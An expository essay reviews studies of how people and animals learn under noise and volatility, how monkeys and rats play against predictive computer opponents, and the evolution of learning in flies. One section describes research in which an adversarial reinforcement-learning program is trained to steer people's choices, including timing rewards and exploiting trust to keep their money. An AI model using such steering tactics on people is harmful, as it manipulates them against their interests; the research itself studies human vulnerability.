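From 2010 onwards, Matthew Nassar and colleagues studied a task in which participants predicted the next number in a sequence. The numbers scattered around a hidden average that occasionally jumped. The amount of scatter, or noise, varied between blocks, independently of the jumps. According to Piray and Daw's summary, participants' learning rates rose after a jump, were higher for larger errors, and were lower in blocks with more noise.

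*Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence* gives the learning rate of a nearly ideal learner in this type of task:

learning rate = Ω + (1 − Ω)(1 − υ).

Ω is the probability that the average has just jumped, and υ is the learner's confidence in its estimate before the new number arrived. The learning rate is 1 if a jump is certain, so the learner takes the latest number as its new estimate, and 1 − υ if a jump is impossible, so a confident learner hardly changes its estimate.

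Suppose the numbers run from 0 to 300, the average jumps about once in ten rounds and can land anywhere, and the learner's confidence is 0.9. If we ignore any error in the learner's current estimate, the results are roughly:

| Noise (standard deviation) | Prediction error | Probability of a jump | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 40 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

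An error of 40 almost certainly means a jump when the noise is low, but it is probably scatter when the noise is twice as large, so the learner has to know how much noise to expect.

People may not need to do the full Bayesian calculation. Wilson, Nassar and Gold showed in *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* (2013) that a few simple learners, each with its own fixed learning rate, can together approximate it. The combined estimate relies more on the fast learners after a jump and more on the slow ones later. Wilson and colleagues reported that such a mixture also matched human predictions, but in a *Correction* (2018) they disclosed an error that changed some of the results.

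### One surprise, two explanations

Piray and Daw's model estimates noise and volatility together. It keeps many candidate pairs of values, runs a Kalman filter for each pair, and gives more weight to the pairs that predict the outcomes well.

For example, suppose a learner expects a reward of 50 and receives 80. The variance of its uncertainty about the true value is 10, and it is considering two explanations:

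| | Mostly volatility | Mostly noise |
|---|---|---|
| Volatility variance | 110 | 5 |
| Noise variance | 30 | 135 |
| Learning rate | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| New estimate | 74 | 53 |

Under the first explanation, the true value has probably moved, so the learner should largely abandon its old estimate. Under the second, the 80 was mostly luck and the old estimate is still nearly right. The learner can't tell which explanation is correct from this outcome alone, because the three variances add up to 150 in both cases, making an 80 equally likely.

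The next outcome helps tell the two explanations apart. An outcome of 78 is about seven times as probable under the volatility explanation, which predicted 74, as under the noise explanation, which predicted 53. An outcome of 52 is about four and a half times as probable under the noise explanation. The next outcome is informative because surprising outcomes tend to be followed by similar ones after a real change, while noise in one outcome does not affect the next.

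Noise and volatility are competing explanations for scatter in what a learner observes, so misjudging one distorts the estimate of the other. A learner that can't detect changes in noise attributes extra scatter to volatility, so it learns faster in a noisy environment, when it should learn more slowly. A learner that can't detect changes in volatility makes the opposite mistake and learns more slowly when the rule is changing. Statisticians call this a failure of *explaining away*, because the learner is missing a cause that would have explained the scatter without the other.

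Piray and Daw used simulations to reinterpret earlier findings about anxiety and brain damage. Researchers had said that anxious people process volatility abnormally. Piray and Daw suggest that anxious people may instead fail to recognise noise, and so treat bad luck as a sign that things have changed. The earlier experiments varied only volatility, so they can't show which account is right. Piray and Daw therefore proposed experiments that vary both volatility and noise.

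### An experiment in which people missed the noise

In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) ran such an experiment with 70 people. On each trial, participants chose one of two shapes. Each trial divided a possible win of £1 and a possible loss of £1 between the shapes, so a participant whose shape won 70p could infer that the other would have won 30p. The noise and volatility of the wins and losses varied independently across six blocks of 60 trials.

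Blocks with high volatility and low noise covered about the same range of amounts as blocks with low volatility and high noise, so participants couldn't tell them apart by the size of the variation. They had to notice whether high amounts tended to follow high ones. Pulcu and Browning argue that earlier studies made the distinction easier. In those studies, people lowered their learning rates in response to noise when the experimenter told them how noisy the outcomes were, or when the noise was much smaller than the real changes.

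Participants chose the better shape on 71 per cent of trials. Pulcu and Browning estimated each person's learning rates in each block and did the same for an ideal Bayesian learner given the same outcomes. The table gives the F-statistic for each effect, which compares the size of the effect with the scatter in the data. Here, a value above about 3.9 is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

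| Learner | Effect of higher volatility | Effect of higher noise |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Faster learning (22.2) | No significant effect (0.63) |
| Ideal learner | Faster learning (422) | Slower learning (21.2) |
| Learner with coarse estimates | Faster learning (59) | No significant effect (2.3) |

The average effect of noise combines different results from the low- and high-volatility blocks. When volatility was low, more noise significantly raised participants' learning rates, which is the wrong response. When volatility was high, more noise lowered them slightly, but not significantly. In a simpler analysis of how often people followed the last outcome, noise also had a small effect in the wrong direction.

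To explain this, Pulcu and Browning impaired the ideal learner in several ways. A version that couldn't track changes in noise learned much faster when noise rose, and one that couldn't track changes in volatility learned more slowly when volatility rose. Neither resembled the participants. The closest match was a learner that tracked both, but only coarsely. The ideal learner spreads its beliefs over many possible levels of noise and volatility, while the coarse one has fewer levels, in the extreme case only "high" and "low".

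Suppose a learner can represent the noise variance only as 25 or 400, and the true variance rises from 25 to 60. A variance of 25 still fits the outcomes better than 400, so the learner attributes the extra scatter to volatility and learns faster. On this account, people respond sensibly to their estimates of noise, but the estimates are poor.

The coarse model resembles participants partly by design, because Pulcu and Browning chose the degree of coarseness that best matched each person's choices. But it predicted those choices better than two standard learning models, after each model was penalized for its number of fitted values. The ideal learner also responded much less to noise than to volatility, and a weak response to noise would have been hard to detect with 70 participants.

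### A larger experiment with the opposite result

Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, tested 2,532 people online and found that they responded correctly to noise. Participants moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird's movements created volatility, and wind that blew the bags off course created noise. The four blocks covered every combination of high and low volatility and noise. Fang and Piray calculated each person's learning rate directly from how far they moved the bucket after missing by a given distance.

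On average, people learned faster when the bird was more volatile (t = 10.7) and more slowly when the wind was stronger (t = −22.1). Here, t-values above about 2 or below about −2 are significant. Fang and Piray report that this replicates an earlier experiment by Piray and Daw. In a second study, 723 people did two tasks in which each outcome was either a success or a failure, and the average responses were again in the right direction. That evidence is less direct because the learning rates came from a fitted model that itself distinguishes noise from volatility.

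People differed widely around these averages. If the individual effects in the bird task followed a normal curve, these t-values would imply that about 58 per cent of participants learned faster with more volatility and about 67 per cent learned more slowly with more noise. Some of the others may also have adjusted in the right direction, since each person's learning rate is only an estimate.

Fang and Piray looked for the two kinds of faulty learner that Piray and Daw's model predicts. They classified 349 people as blind to noise, 315 as blind to volatility, and 526 as clearly sensitive to both. More than half of the sample fell into none of these groups. The noise-blind group scored higher than the volatility-blind group on symptoms of anxiety and depression, and lower on symptoms related to gambling and similar behaviour.

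The link between anxiety and noise is weaker than this comparison suggests. Across the whole sample, people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression had higher learning rates in general, but they responded to noise no differently from other people. People with more gambling-related symptoms responded less to volatility.

Both experiments varied noise and volatility independently, so the design alone doesn't explain why their results differ. One possible reason is that Fang and Piray's participants knew from the story that the bird and the wind were separate. They also had only one quantity to follow, while Pulcu and Browning's participants had to track both wins and losses.

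### Jumps and drift

Another possible reason is that people had different ideas about how the environment changes. In *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, Foucault, Weber and Hunt (2026) compared jumps with gradual drift in two experiments with 30 people each. Participants moved a paddle around a ring to catch beams from a star. The average direction of the beams jumped about once in 16 trials in one experiment and drifted a little on every trial in the other. The experimenters told participants which kind of change to expect, but not how often or how far the direction would change.

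If the direction jumps, a small error is probably noise and a large one probably means a jump, so an ideal learner's learning rate should rise steeply with the size of the error. If the direction drifts, each error reflects both drift and noise, so the learning rate should be roughly constant. People showed both patterns. In the first experiment, every participant was closer to the model that assumes jumps than to the one that assumes drift. In the second experiment, this was true of 10 per cent of participants.

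Participants also chose between a small paddle, which scored 10 points for a catch, and one twice as wide, which scored 5. A miss cost 10 points with either. The beams had a standard deviation of 10 degrees at some times and 30 degrees at others. With a perfectly aimed paddle, the average scores would be:

| Noise | Small paddle | Large paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| High | 3.7 | 4.3 |

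The choice of paddle therefore shows how much noise a participant expects. In the experiment with jumps, people used the large paddle on 18 per cent of trials when noise was low and 49 per cent when it was high. They used it more often for about ten trials after the noise increased and for about two trials after a jump in direction, so they could apparently tell a wider scatter from a new average.

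Foucault and colleagues use their models to reinterpret the conflicting results on noise. For an error of a given size, more noise should lower the learning rate. But more noise also produces larger errors, and a learner that expects jumps responds strongly to large errors. Even an ideal learner's average learning rate can therefore rise with noise. They suggest that Pulcu and Browning's participants, who hadn't been told how the amounts would change, looked for jumps that weren't there. Piray and Daw's participants had less reason to look for jumps because they knew that the value moved on every trial. Herce Castañón and colleagues likewise argue that unclear or incomplete instructions leave people unsure what kind of environment they are in.

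This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same task and telling only one group how the environment changes. If Foucault and colleagues are right, noise should raise the learning rate in the group without instructions and lower it in the group with them.

Three reviewers praised the study but questioned how strongly it supports the ideal-learner account. One pointed out that people often left the paddle where it was. After the smallest errors in the experiment with jumps, they did so on about 80 per cent of trials. This could make a fixed learning rate appear to rise with the size of the error. Suppose a person has a learning rate of 0.5 whenever they move the paddle, but moves it after only 20 per cent of small errors and after every large one. Their average learning rate will appear to be 0.1 for small errors and 0.5 for large ones. The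 reviewer asked for a comparison with a simple learner that has a fixed learning rate and the same tendency to leave the paddle in place.

Foucault and colleagues had already repeated the analysis using only the trials on which people moved the paddle. In the experiment with jumps, the learning rate still rose more steeply with the error, which partly answers the objection. The evidence from paddle size doesn't depend on these learning rates.

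The reviewers also objected that the study compared average patterns without fitting the models to individuals, and that some people may use a mixture of the two strategies. Foucault and colleagues agreed to fit the models, test the simpler learner and consider mixtures.

### Slower learning in volatile orchards

Even the response to volatility may depend on the task. *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments* (Lloyd, McKay and Furl, 2025) studied 181 adolescents and adults who picked apples on a computer screen. Each tree yielded fewer apples with every harvest, and participants had to decide when to spend six seconds travelling to a new one. To decide well, they had to estimate the orchard's average yield.

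In the stable orchard, new trees started with about 10 apples per harvest. The volatile orchard switched between rich and poor periods every 30 decisions. A tree in a rich period started with about 13 apples and still gave about 9.5 after five further harvests. One in a poor period started with 7 and fell to fewer than 2. Simulations showed that the best learning rate was higher in the volatile orchard, but participants' estimated learning rates were lower there, contrary to the prediction Lloyd and colleagues registered before looking at the data.

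Participants nevertheless left trees sooner in rich periods than in poor ones, which shows that they noticed the changes. Their choices were also more random in the volatile orchard, which had been a good strategy in the simulations. Participants with a larger increase in randomness collected slightly more apples. Randomness can help because occasionally leaving a tree that seems worth staying at can reveal that the rest of the orchard has improved.

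Lloyd and colleagues caution that their model couldn't recover some learning rates accurately from simulated data, so the difference in learning rates may be an artefact. The apparent randomness could also mean that the model describes people's choices less well in the volatile orchard. The study is therefore weak evidence that people learn more slowly in volatile environments, but it suggests that they can adapt in ways other than changing their learning rate.

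### Different strategies behind one average

In *Widely used bandit tasks elicit diverging belief updating phenotypes in healthy adults*, Kiely, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that small changes to a task can affect how people learn. They gave 120 adults six tasks in which the best option sometimes changed. Three were slot-machine games with immediate rewards or losses. The other three had a fishing theme, and participants had to infer the best option without feedback on each choice.

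In these tasks, it is best to revise beliefs quickly when uncertain and more slowly when confident. With three slot machines, the ideal speed falls from about 1 (the fastest possible) to 0.65 as confidence rises. People came close to this pattern in all three fishing tasks and in the standard game with three slot machines. But their average speed hardly changed with confidence when there were only two slot machines, or when three machines took money away instead of paying it out.

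The average was flat because some people slowed down as they became more confident, while others sped up. With two slot machines, both groups did about equally well. In the game with losses, speeding up hurt performance, yet 22 of 53 participants did it. The best strategy in that game is the same as in the standard game, so the difference must come from how people respond to losses.

Kiely and colleagues found this with a new model that allows learning to speed up as confidence rises, which most earlier models rule out. The new model fitted better than four other models in their main comparison, but that comparison used only the standard fishing and slot-machine tasks, where the two opposing groups did not appear. The split in the game with losses needs replication, ideally with a measure that doesn't depend on the model.

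### Environments that don't react

In Ortega and Legg's terms, the environments in these tasks are all indifferent, because nothing in them learns from the participant or tries to mislead them. The next bag of coins, beam or winning colour doesn't depend on what the participant has predicted. The apple trees do yield less as people pick from them, but the rate of decline doesn't depend on how anyone decides when to leave.

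A participant can therefore learn at the right speed without considering whether the outcomes depend on their own behaviour. But if the bird could predict where the same person would put the bucket, it could make them miss every time, as the opponent does in matching pennies.

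## Experiments with opponents that learn

Researchers have built opponents that predict a subject's behaviour. Most of them play matching pennies or a similar game against monkeys, rodents or people, and use patterns in the subject's past choices to predict the next one.

### Monkeys against three programs

Lee, Conroy and colleagues (2004), in *Reinforcement learning and decision making in monkeys during a competitive game*, trained three rhesus monkeys to play matching pennies against a computer. In each round, a monkey looked at one of two green discs and got a drop of fruit juice if the computer had chosen the same disc. Soltani, Lee and Wang (2006), in *Neural mechanism for stochastic behaviour during a competitive game*, describe the three programs that the monkeys faced in turn:

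1. The random program chose each disc with a probability of one half.
2. The choice tracker calculated how often the monkey had chosen each disc that day, both overall and after each sequence of up to four earlier choices. If any of these frequencies differed significantly from one half, the program used the one that differed most. For example, if the monkey looked right 70 per cent of the time after two looks to the left, the program chose right only 30 per cent of the time in that situation.
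3. The reward tracker did the same, but also checked whether the monkey's choices depended on earlier rewards.

The table shows the three monkeys' results as percentages. *Win-stay, lose-switch* means repeating a choice that won and changing one that lost.

| Program | Looked right | Used win-stay, lose-switch | Won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 70, 90, 33 | 67, 51, 57 | 50, 50, 49 |
| Choice tracker | 49, 51, 49 | 65, 73, 63 | 49, 49, 50 |
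| Reward tracker | 49, 49, 47 | 55, 53, 57 | 48, 47, 48 |

Against the random program, every choice wins half the time, so the monkeys lost nothing by favouring one side, and all three did. Soltani and colleagues suggest that such a preference can grow by itself. In their model, a disc gains value whenever the monkey chooses it, and gains more if juice follows. A disc that the monkey chooses slightly more often therefore gains value faster, and the monkey then chooses it even more. Let α be the share of a disc's value that remains from one round to the next, and Δ the sum of the gains after a win and after a loss. An even split between the discs is unstable if

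(1 − α)/Δ < 0.25.

The values for the three monkeys were 0.23, 0.10 and 0.23, and the monkey with 0.10 looked to the right 90 per cent of the time.

The choice tracker made a favoured disc win less often, and the side preferences almost disappeared. But the monkeys gradually relied more on win-stay, lose-switch, which in matching pennies means copying the computer's last choice. While the computer chooses at random, a monkey that copies it makes a random series of choices too, so a program that ignores rewards can't find a pattern in them. The reward tracker could detect the copying, and the monkeys then did it much less. They still won 47 or 48 per cent of rounds, close to the 50 per cent that random choices would have won.

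*Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games* (Harré, 2018) reanalysed more than 260,000 rounds from these experiments. The monkeys' choices came to depend more on the previous round when they played the choice tracker, and less when they played the reward tracker. Harré doubts that the monkeys followed win-stay, lose-switch, because copying the computer's last choice is a simpler rule that leads to the same choices.

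Monkeys may not need a special ability to choose at random. Seo and Lee (2008), in *Cortical mechanisms for reinforcement learning in competitive games*, found that a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm accounted well for the monkeys' departures from ideal play. Such a learner develops only weak habits if its opponent makes every habit lose. Monkeys can also go beyond simple reinforcement learning. Yale Daily News describes a later experiment in which the computer exploited the monkeys' tendency to repeat rewarded choices, and the monkeys won more over time by countering its strategy.

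### Rats that stopped learning from outcomes

In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex* (2014), Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues gave rats stronger opponents. In each round, a rat chose between two ports and got a reward only if the computer failed to predict its choice. The weak opponent was similar to the reward tracker. The intermediate opponent exploited any bias without waiting for it to become statistically significant. The strong opponent used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak patterns into one prediction.

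To compare the opponents, Tervo and colleagues took the choices that rats had made against the weak opponent and replayed them against the other two. The rats had won 41.6 per cent of these rounds. The same choices would have won 34.4 per cent against the intermediate opponent and 30.6 per cent against the strong one.

Some rats eventually won up to 60 per cent of rounds against the weak opponent. Random choice wins half on average, so these rats must have learned to anticipate some of the program's predictions. Rats that played the stronger opponents made choices with fewer patterns than rats that played the weak one, so they won about as often in their first session.

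These rats had either found subtler strategies or stopped using past outcomes. To find out which, Tervo and colleagues secretly changed the game so that the sequence left-left-right always earned a reward and other choices did so only occasionally. A rat choosing at random would win about 16 per cent of rounds, and one that kept repeating the sequence would win 33 per cent.

By the third session, the eight rats that had previously played the intermediate opponent won 23.8 per cent of rounds, about the same as rats with more than 15 sessions of practice. The 16 rats that had played the strong opponent won 14.5 per cent, no better than chance. In the first session, both groups had produced the sequence about equally often and got rewards for it, so the rats that had played the strong opponent had not simply missed it.

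Tervo and colleagues also simulated learners that track how well each choice has worked after each recent sequence of choices. They tried many settings, but no simulated learner matched the rats by doing as well against the strong opponent and then as badly with the hidden sequence. The rats therefore seem to have stopped learning from outcomes. But this test came after the strong opponent had been removed, so it doesn't directly show how the rats chose while playing against it.

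### The brain's switch

The *anterior cingulate cortex* is a region near the front of the brain that seems to store part of an animal's model of its environment. Tervo and colleagues injected it with a drug that silences neurons for about two hours. Rats that had learned the hidden sequence largely stopped producing it, and their reward rate fell from 25.1 to 16.7 per cent. Against the intermediate opponent, silencing the region raised the rats' reward rate from 44.5 to 47.6 per cent, because their choices became harder to predict. Against the strong opponent, it made no detectable difference, as we would expect if the rats had already stopped using their model of the game. But that comparison included only six rats, so it could have missed a small effect.

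*Noradrenaline*, also called norepinephrine, is a chemical messenger that neurons in a small part of the brainstem, the locus coeruleus, release throughout much of the brain. Earlier research had linked it to giving up a model that no longer works. Tervo and colleagues genetically altered these neurons to respond to a particular drug. By injecting the drug into the anterior cingulate cortex, they could then raise or lower the release of noradrenaline there. The table shows how well the rats did in their third session with the hidden sequence:

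| Previous opponent | Noradrenaline release | Rounds won (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | Normal | 23.8 |
| Intermediate | Raised | 12.7 |
| Strong | Normal | 14.5 |
| Strong | Lowered | 22.2 |

Raising noradrenaline in rats that could still learn made them behave like rats that had faced the strong opponent. Lowering it in rats that had stopped learning restored their learning. Raising it while rats played the intermediate opponent increased their reward rate from 41.4 to 48.3 per cent. Each group with altered neurons had only five rats. But the drug had opposite effects depending on how the neurons had been altered, so a side effect of the drug is unlikely to explain these results. Suppressing the region's supply of dopamine, another messenger, did not restore learning.

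These results suggest that noradrenaline in this region controls how much a rat's choices depend on its model of the game. Tervo and colleagues think that rats switch to random choice after repeatedly failing to model the opponent. They can't prove that the choices are truly random. Against the strong opponent, the rats won about 48 per cent of rounds, slightly below the 50 per cent expected from random choice.

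Ignoring outcomes protects a rat from the opponent, but it also keeps the rat from noticing that the opponent has gone. According to HHMI, the medical institute where the team works, the rats could get stuck in this state for quite some time. Tervo and colleagues compare it to learned helplessness, in which people or animals stop trying to influence events after repeated failure.

Later studies support parts of this account. In *The Projection-Specific Noradrenergic Modulation of Perseverative Spatial Behavior in Adult Male Rats*, Kabanova, Fedorov and Eschenko (2024) moved the rewards in a maze. Rats with less noradrenaline in the anterior cingulate cortex kept returning to empty arms for longer, as if they were slower to abandon their old model. But their rate of learning didn't change, and reducing noradrenaline throughout the brain made rats less persistent.

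Noradrenaline also seems to be involved in learning from outcomes, which doesn't fit the idea of a simple switch that turns learning off. In *Topographic structure and function of locus coeruleus noradrenaline neurons* (2026), some of the neurons that release it became active when mice changed their choice and responded to errors in predicting rewards. *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* (Wang, Ortega and colleagues, 2022) measured pupil size, a rough indicator of noradrenaline, while five mice played matching pennies. Changes in pupil size were related to how the mice updated the value of each option, but not to how they chose next. However, the mice played an opponent like the rats' weak one, so they may never have had a reason to switch to random choice.

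In *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission* (2016), rats playing against a program that detected patterns kept changing their choice after losses throughout training and testing, although this reduced their rewards. The paper speculates that primates are better at suppressing this habit.

### People against random and predictable opponents

Sundvall and Dyson (2022), in *Breaking the bonds of reinforcement*, asked 40 people to play rock, paper, scissors against two types of computer opponent, neither of which learned. The unexploitable opponent played rock, paper and scissors 30 times each in random order. The exploitable one, in 70 per cent of rounds, played the move that its own last move would have beaten. After rock, for example, it usually played scissors.

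Against the unexploitable opponent, the participants' choices were close to random on average, without the usual tendency to repeat winning moves and change losing ones. But individual participants differed. Sundvall and Dyson tested whether each person favoured any type of move after a win, a loss or a draw. Only 9 of the 40 participants in one block of rounds, and 11 in another, showed no significant bias in any of the nine tests. If everyone had chosen at random, at least about 25 should have shown none.

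These biases didn't affect how often participants won, since every strategy wins a third of the time against a random opponent. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well people can defend themselves against an opponent that learns from their choices. The monkeys had much stronger preferences when they played their random program. One possible reason is that Sundvall and Dyson told participants that each opponent played in a certain way, which may have encouraged them to keep trying new ideas.

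Against the exploitable opponent, participants won 49 per cent of rounds and lost 24 per cent. Someone who knew the rule could have won about 80 per cent. Participants were most likely to find the best reply after a win and least likely after a loss, even though the best reply after a win required them to abandon the move that had just won. For example, someone who had beaten rock with paper should have played rock next, to beat the expected scissors. In a second experiment with a different rule, 40 people won about 47 per cent of rounds.

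People can therefore discover a fixed rule, but programs may be better at it. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) had people play against learning algorithms and found that the algorithms were more sensitive than the people to opportunities to exploit an opponent.

### Training a program to steer people

An opponent doesn't have to make people lose in order to control them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained programs to steer people towards particular choices. Their method has four steps:

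1. Record how people behave in a task when nobody is trying to steer them.
2. Train a *recurrent neural network*, a model that keeps a running summary of past events, to predict people's next choices.
3. Let a second program, the adversary, practise on this simulated person. The adversary learns by reinforcement, getting a reward when the simulated person does what the researchers want.
4. Use the adversary on new people. The network tracks what each person does and passes its summary to the adversary, which decides what the person will see or receive next.

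Practising on a simulation makes the method feasible, because the adversary needs far more practice than real people could provide.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent for each smiley face. The adversary tried to make them prefer one of the squares, the target. Before each choice, it decided whether each square would pay, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each over the whole task, so it couldn't simply make the target pay more often. Dezfouli and colleagues trained the network on data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected without any bias.

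The adversary succeeded by timing its rewards. In simulations, it assigned rewards to the target when the person was likely to choose it, and to the other square when the person was unlikely to choose that square and so unlikely to see them. Once the person had settled on the target, an occasional reward was enough to maintain the preference. If the person tried the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded choices of the target more often. The person also tended to switch back to the target after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the adversary assigned a reward to the other square at that moment.

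These tactics depend on an accurate model of the learner. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against *Q-learning*, a simple reinforcement-learning algorithm, and it made the algorithm choose the target 73 per cent of the time. The same adversary achieved only 58 per cent against the simulated person, and the adversary trained on human data achieved 55 per cent against Q-learning. An adversary could steer people because they respond to rewards in similar ways, so a model trained on one group could predict another.

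In the second task, people saw 350 shapes and had to press a key for the common type but not for the rare one, which made up a tenth of them. The adversary was oblivious, meaning that it chose the order of the shapes without receiving anyone's responses. The 139 people who faced it made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. People tend to make more errors on the rare shapes as the task goes on, so the adversary placed more of these shapes towards the end. It still spread them out, because a cluster would have made people more careful.

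The third task was a ten-round trust game. In each round, a person received 20 units and could invest some of them. The experimenters tripled the investment and passed it to the adversary, which decided how much to return. One version of the adversary tried to earn as much as possible, and another tried to make both players' total earnings equal. The first version was tested on 209 people and the second on 155, and each did significantly better at its own aim than a partner that repaid at random. People invested more after a generous repayment, so the profit-seeking adversary began with high repayments and then cut them sharply.

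The method worked in three different tasks, but its effects on people were moderate, and each person took part only briefly. Dezfouli and colleagues did not test whether a warning or more practice would help people resist it.

The task with the two squares comes from a competition whose rules appeared in *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (2019). Researchers could enter either a fixed schedule of rewards or a program that reacts to each person's choices. *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) examines whether quantitative models of choice can bias people more effectively than general psychological principles. In *Beyond intuition*, a statement publicising the study, Hebrew University reports that well-calibrated models could shape behaviour with "surprising accuracy". *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through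 attraction to patterns* (2025) used the same limit of 25 rewards per option and tried to exploit people's attraction to patterns.

### Why steering is hard to notice

The monkeys and rats changed their behaviour when their habits stopped earning rewards or their predictions kept failing. An adversary that rewards people for doing what it wants gives them no such warning. This comparison is indirect, because none of these experiments tested the same subjects against both types of opponent, and the animals had far more practice than the people. But simple arithmetic shows that people may have little evidence of such an adversary to notice.

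Suppose a person makes 100 choices between the two squares, choosing the target with probability 0.9 in half of the rounds and 0.6 in the other half. The adversary assigns all its rewards, 25 for each square, to the rounds in which that probability is 0.9. On average, the person collects 22.5 of the target's rewards and 2.5 of the other square's. The target therefore yields a reward 30 per cent of the times the person chooses it, and the other square 10 per cent, so the preference for the target seems justified.

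The person earned 25 rewards, the same number they could expect from tossing a coin. Always choosing the target, or always choosing the other square, would also have earned 25, so the person's regret is zero. In Ortega and Legg's terms, the adversary is not indifferent, but someone whose favourite square keeps giving rewards has little reason to vary their strategy and discover this.

In the trust game, steering can cost people money. If someone invests 4 units in an early round, the adversary receives 12 and may return 9 of them. The profit of 5 gives the person a good reason to invest more. If they later invest all 20 units, the adversary receives 60. It repays nothing in the last round, when the person can no longer respond by investing less.

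## Which environments favour learning over fixed responses

The monkeys, rats and people in these experiments could all learn, but animals also respond to many things without learning. Fruit flies with no relevant experience prefer to lay their eggs on fruit containing limonene, a chemical in citrus peel. Laying there helps protect the eggs from parasitic wasps. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) suggests that trial and error could be too great a disadvantage for animals with such short lives. The value of being able to learn depends on the environment, as ecological rationality would suggest, but a changing environment is not enough to make learning useful.

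### Two kinds of predictability

In 1991 the biologist David Stephens distinguished predictability within an animal's lifetime from predictability between generations. Bergman and Feldman (1994), in *On the Evolution of Learning*, summarise his conclusion that learning is an advantage when events change between generations but are regular within one. An inherited response is already right if nothing changes between generations, and if everything keeps changing within a lifetime, experience is out of date before the animal can use it.

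For example, suppose an animal eats ten meals in its life. At each meal it chooses between two plants, A and B, of which exactly one is edible. An animal with a fixed response always eats A. A learner chooses at random for the first three meals, then keeps to the plant that was edible more often. The table shows how many edible meals each gets on average:

| Which plant is edible | Fixed response | Learner |
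|---|---|---|
| A at every meal, in every generation | 10 | 8.5 |
| One plant for life, chosen by a coin toss in each generation | 5 | 8.5 |
| A coin toss decides before each meal | 5 | 5 |
| A at a random 80 per cent of meals, in every generation | 8 | 6.7 |

The learner does better only in the second case. In the first, it loses 1.5 meals finding out something that the other animal inherits. In the third, experience doesn't help, so the learner would fall behind if maintaining the ability to learn took even a small amount of resources. In the fourth, the learner sometimes draws the wrong conclusion from three meals, and even when it draws the right one, it can do no better than always eating A.

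The length of life matters too. Suppose one plant is edible for life, and it is A in a share f of generations. Over n meals, the fixed response gets fn edible meals and the learner gets n − 1.5, so learning pays if

n(1 − f) > 1.5.

If A is the edible plant in half of all generations, learning is better than a fixed response for any animal that eats more than three meals. If A is edible in 90 per cent of generations, learning is better only for an animal that eats more than 15.

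Newly hatched chicks have both fixed and learned responses. Versace and Vallortigara describe how chicks approach face-like patterns before they have ever seen a face, then learn to follow the first conspicuous object they meet, usually their mother. The general layout of a face is the same in every generation, so a chick can inherit a preference for it. The mother's appearance differs from one brood to the next but changes little while her chicks are young, so they have to learn it.

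The averages in the table understate the advantage of learning in the second case, because populations grow by multiplication. Suppose a lineage with a fixed response grows tenfold in good generations and twofold in bad ones. Its average growth is sixfold, but over one generation of each kind it grows only 20-fold. A lineage of learners that grows fivefold every generation grows 25-fold over the same two generations.

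### Flies in designed environments

Stephens's model is hard to test on existing species because nobody knows exactly how their past environments changed. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, add that the definition of change differs markedly between models.

*Experimental evolution* avoids the first problem. Researchers keep populations in environments of their own design for many generations and see what evolves. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015), in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*, contrast this with ordinary breeding. A breeder who wants birds with large beaks mates the birds with the largest beaks. In experimental evolution, a researcher who thinks that large seeds favour large beaks provides large seeds and lets the birds breed.

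A researcher can offer fruit flies two places to lay eggs and make one better by raising a larger share of the eggs laid there. In Burnham and colleagues' example, flies lay 126 eggs in place A and 138 in place B, and the researcher raises about 12 per cent of the eggs from A and 25 per cent from B. An egg in B is then twice as likely to survive, but the next generation still starts with 50 eggs, so crowding doesn't affect the result.

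Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, used experimental evolution in flies to study when learning evolves. Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), describes the two quantities that the experiment varied. The first was the fixity of the best action, meaning how consistently the same action is best across generations. The second was the reliability of experience, meaning how well a fly's own experience indicates the best action.

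Suppose the same place is best in 70 per cent of generations, and experience points to the best place 90 per cent of the time. An inherited preference for that place is then right 70 per cent of the time, while a learner is right 90 per cent of the time. If experience points to the best place only 60 per cent of the time, the inherited preference is better, even though the best place changes just as often.

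After 30 generations, whether learning evolved depended on the combination of fixity and reliability, as the theory predicted. Burnham and colleagues emphasise that some of the environments selected against learning. They also cite a 2003 study by Mery and Kawecki, in which flies that had evolved to learn better were worse at competing with other flies to survive. Learning can therefore have disadvantages beyond the mistakes an animal makes in its first trials.

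### Learning some things more easily than others

In the 1960s the psychologist John Garcia found that rats readily learn to associate a taste with illness but not a light with illness. Biologists can easily think of an evolutionary reason for this, since food often makes animals ill and lights don't. In a news item from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, Dunlap called such explanations "Monday morning quarterbacking", because they start from the known result and work backwards.

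In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) set the environment first and predicted what would evolve. Their flies could learn to avoid quinine, a bitter substance, by associating it with a colour or an odour. The environments differed in how reliable each cue was. For example, if colour indicates the right choice 90 per cent of the time and odour only 50 per cent, a fly that learns from colour will usually choose well, while one that learns from odour will do no better than chance.

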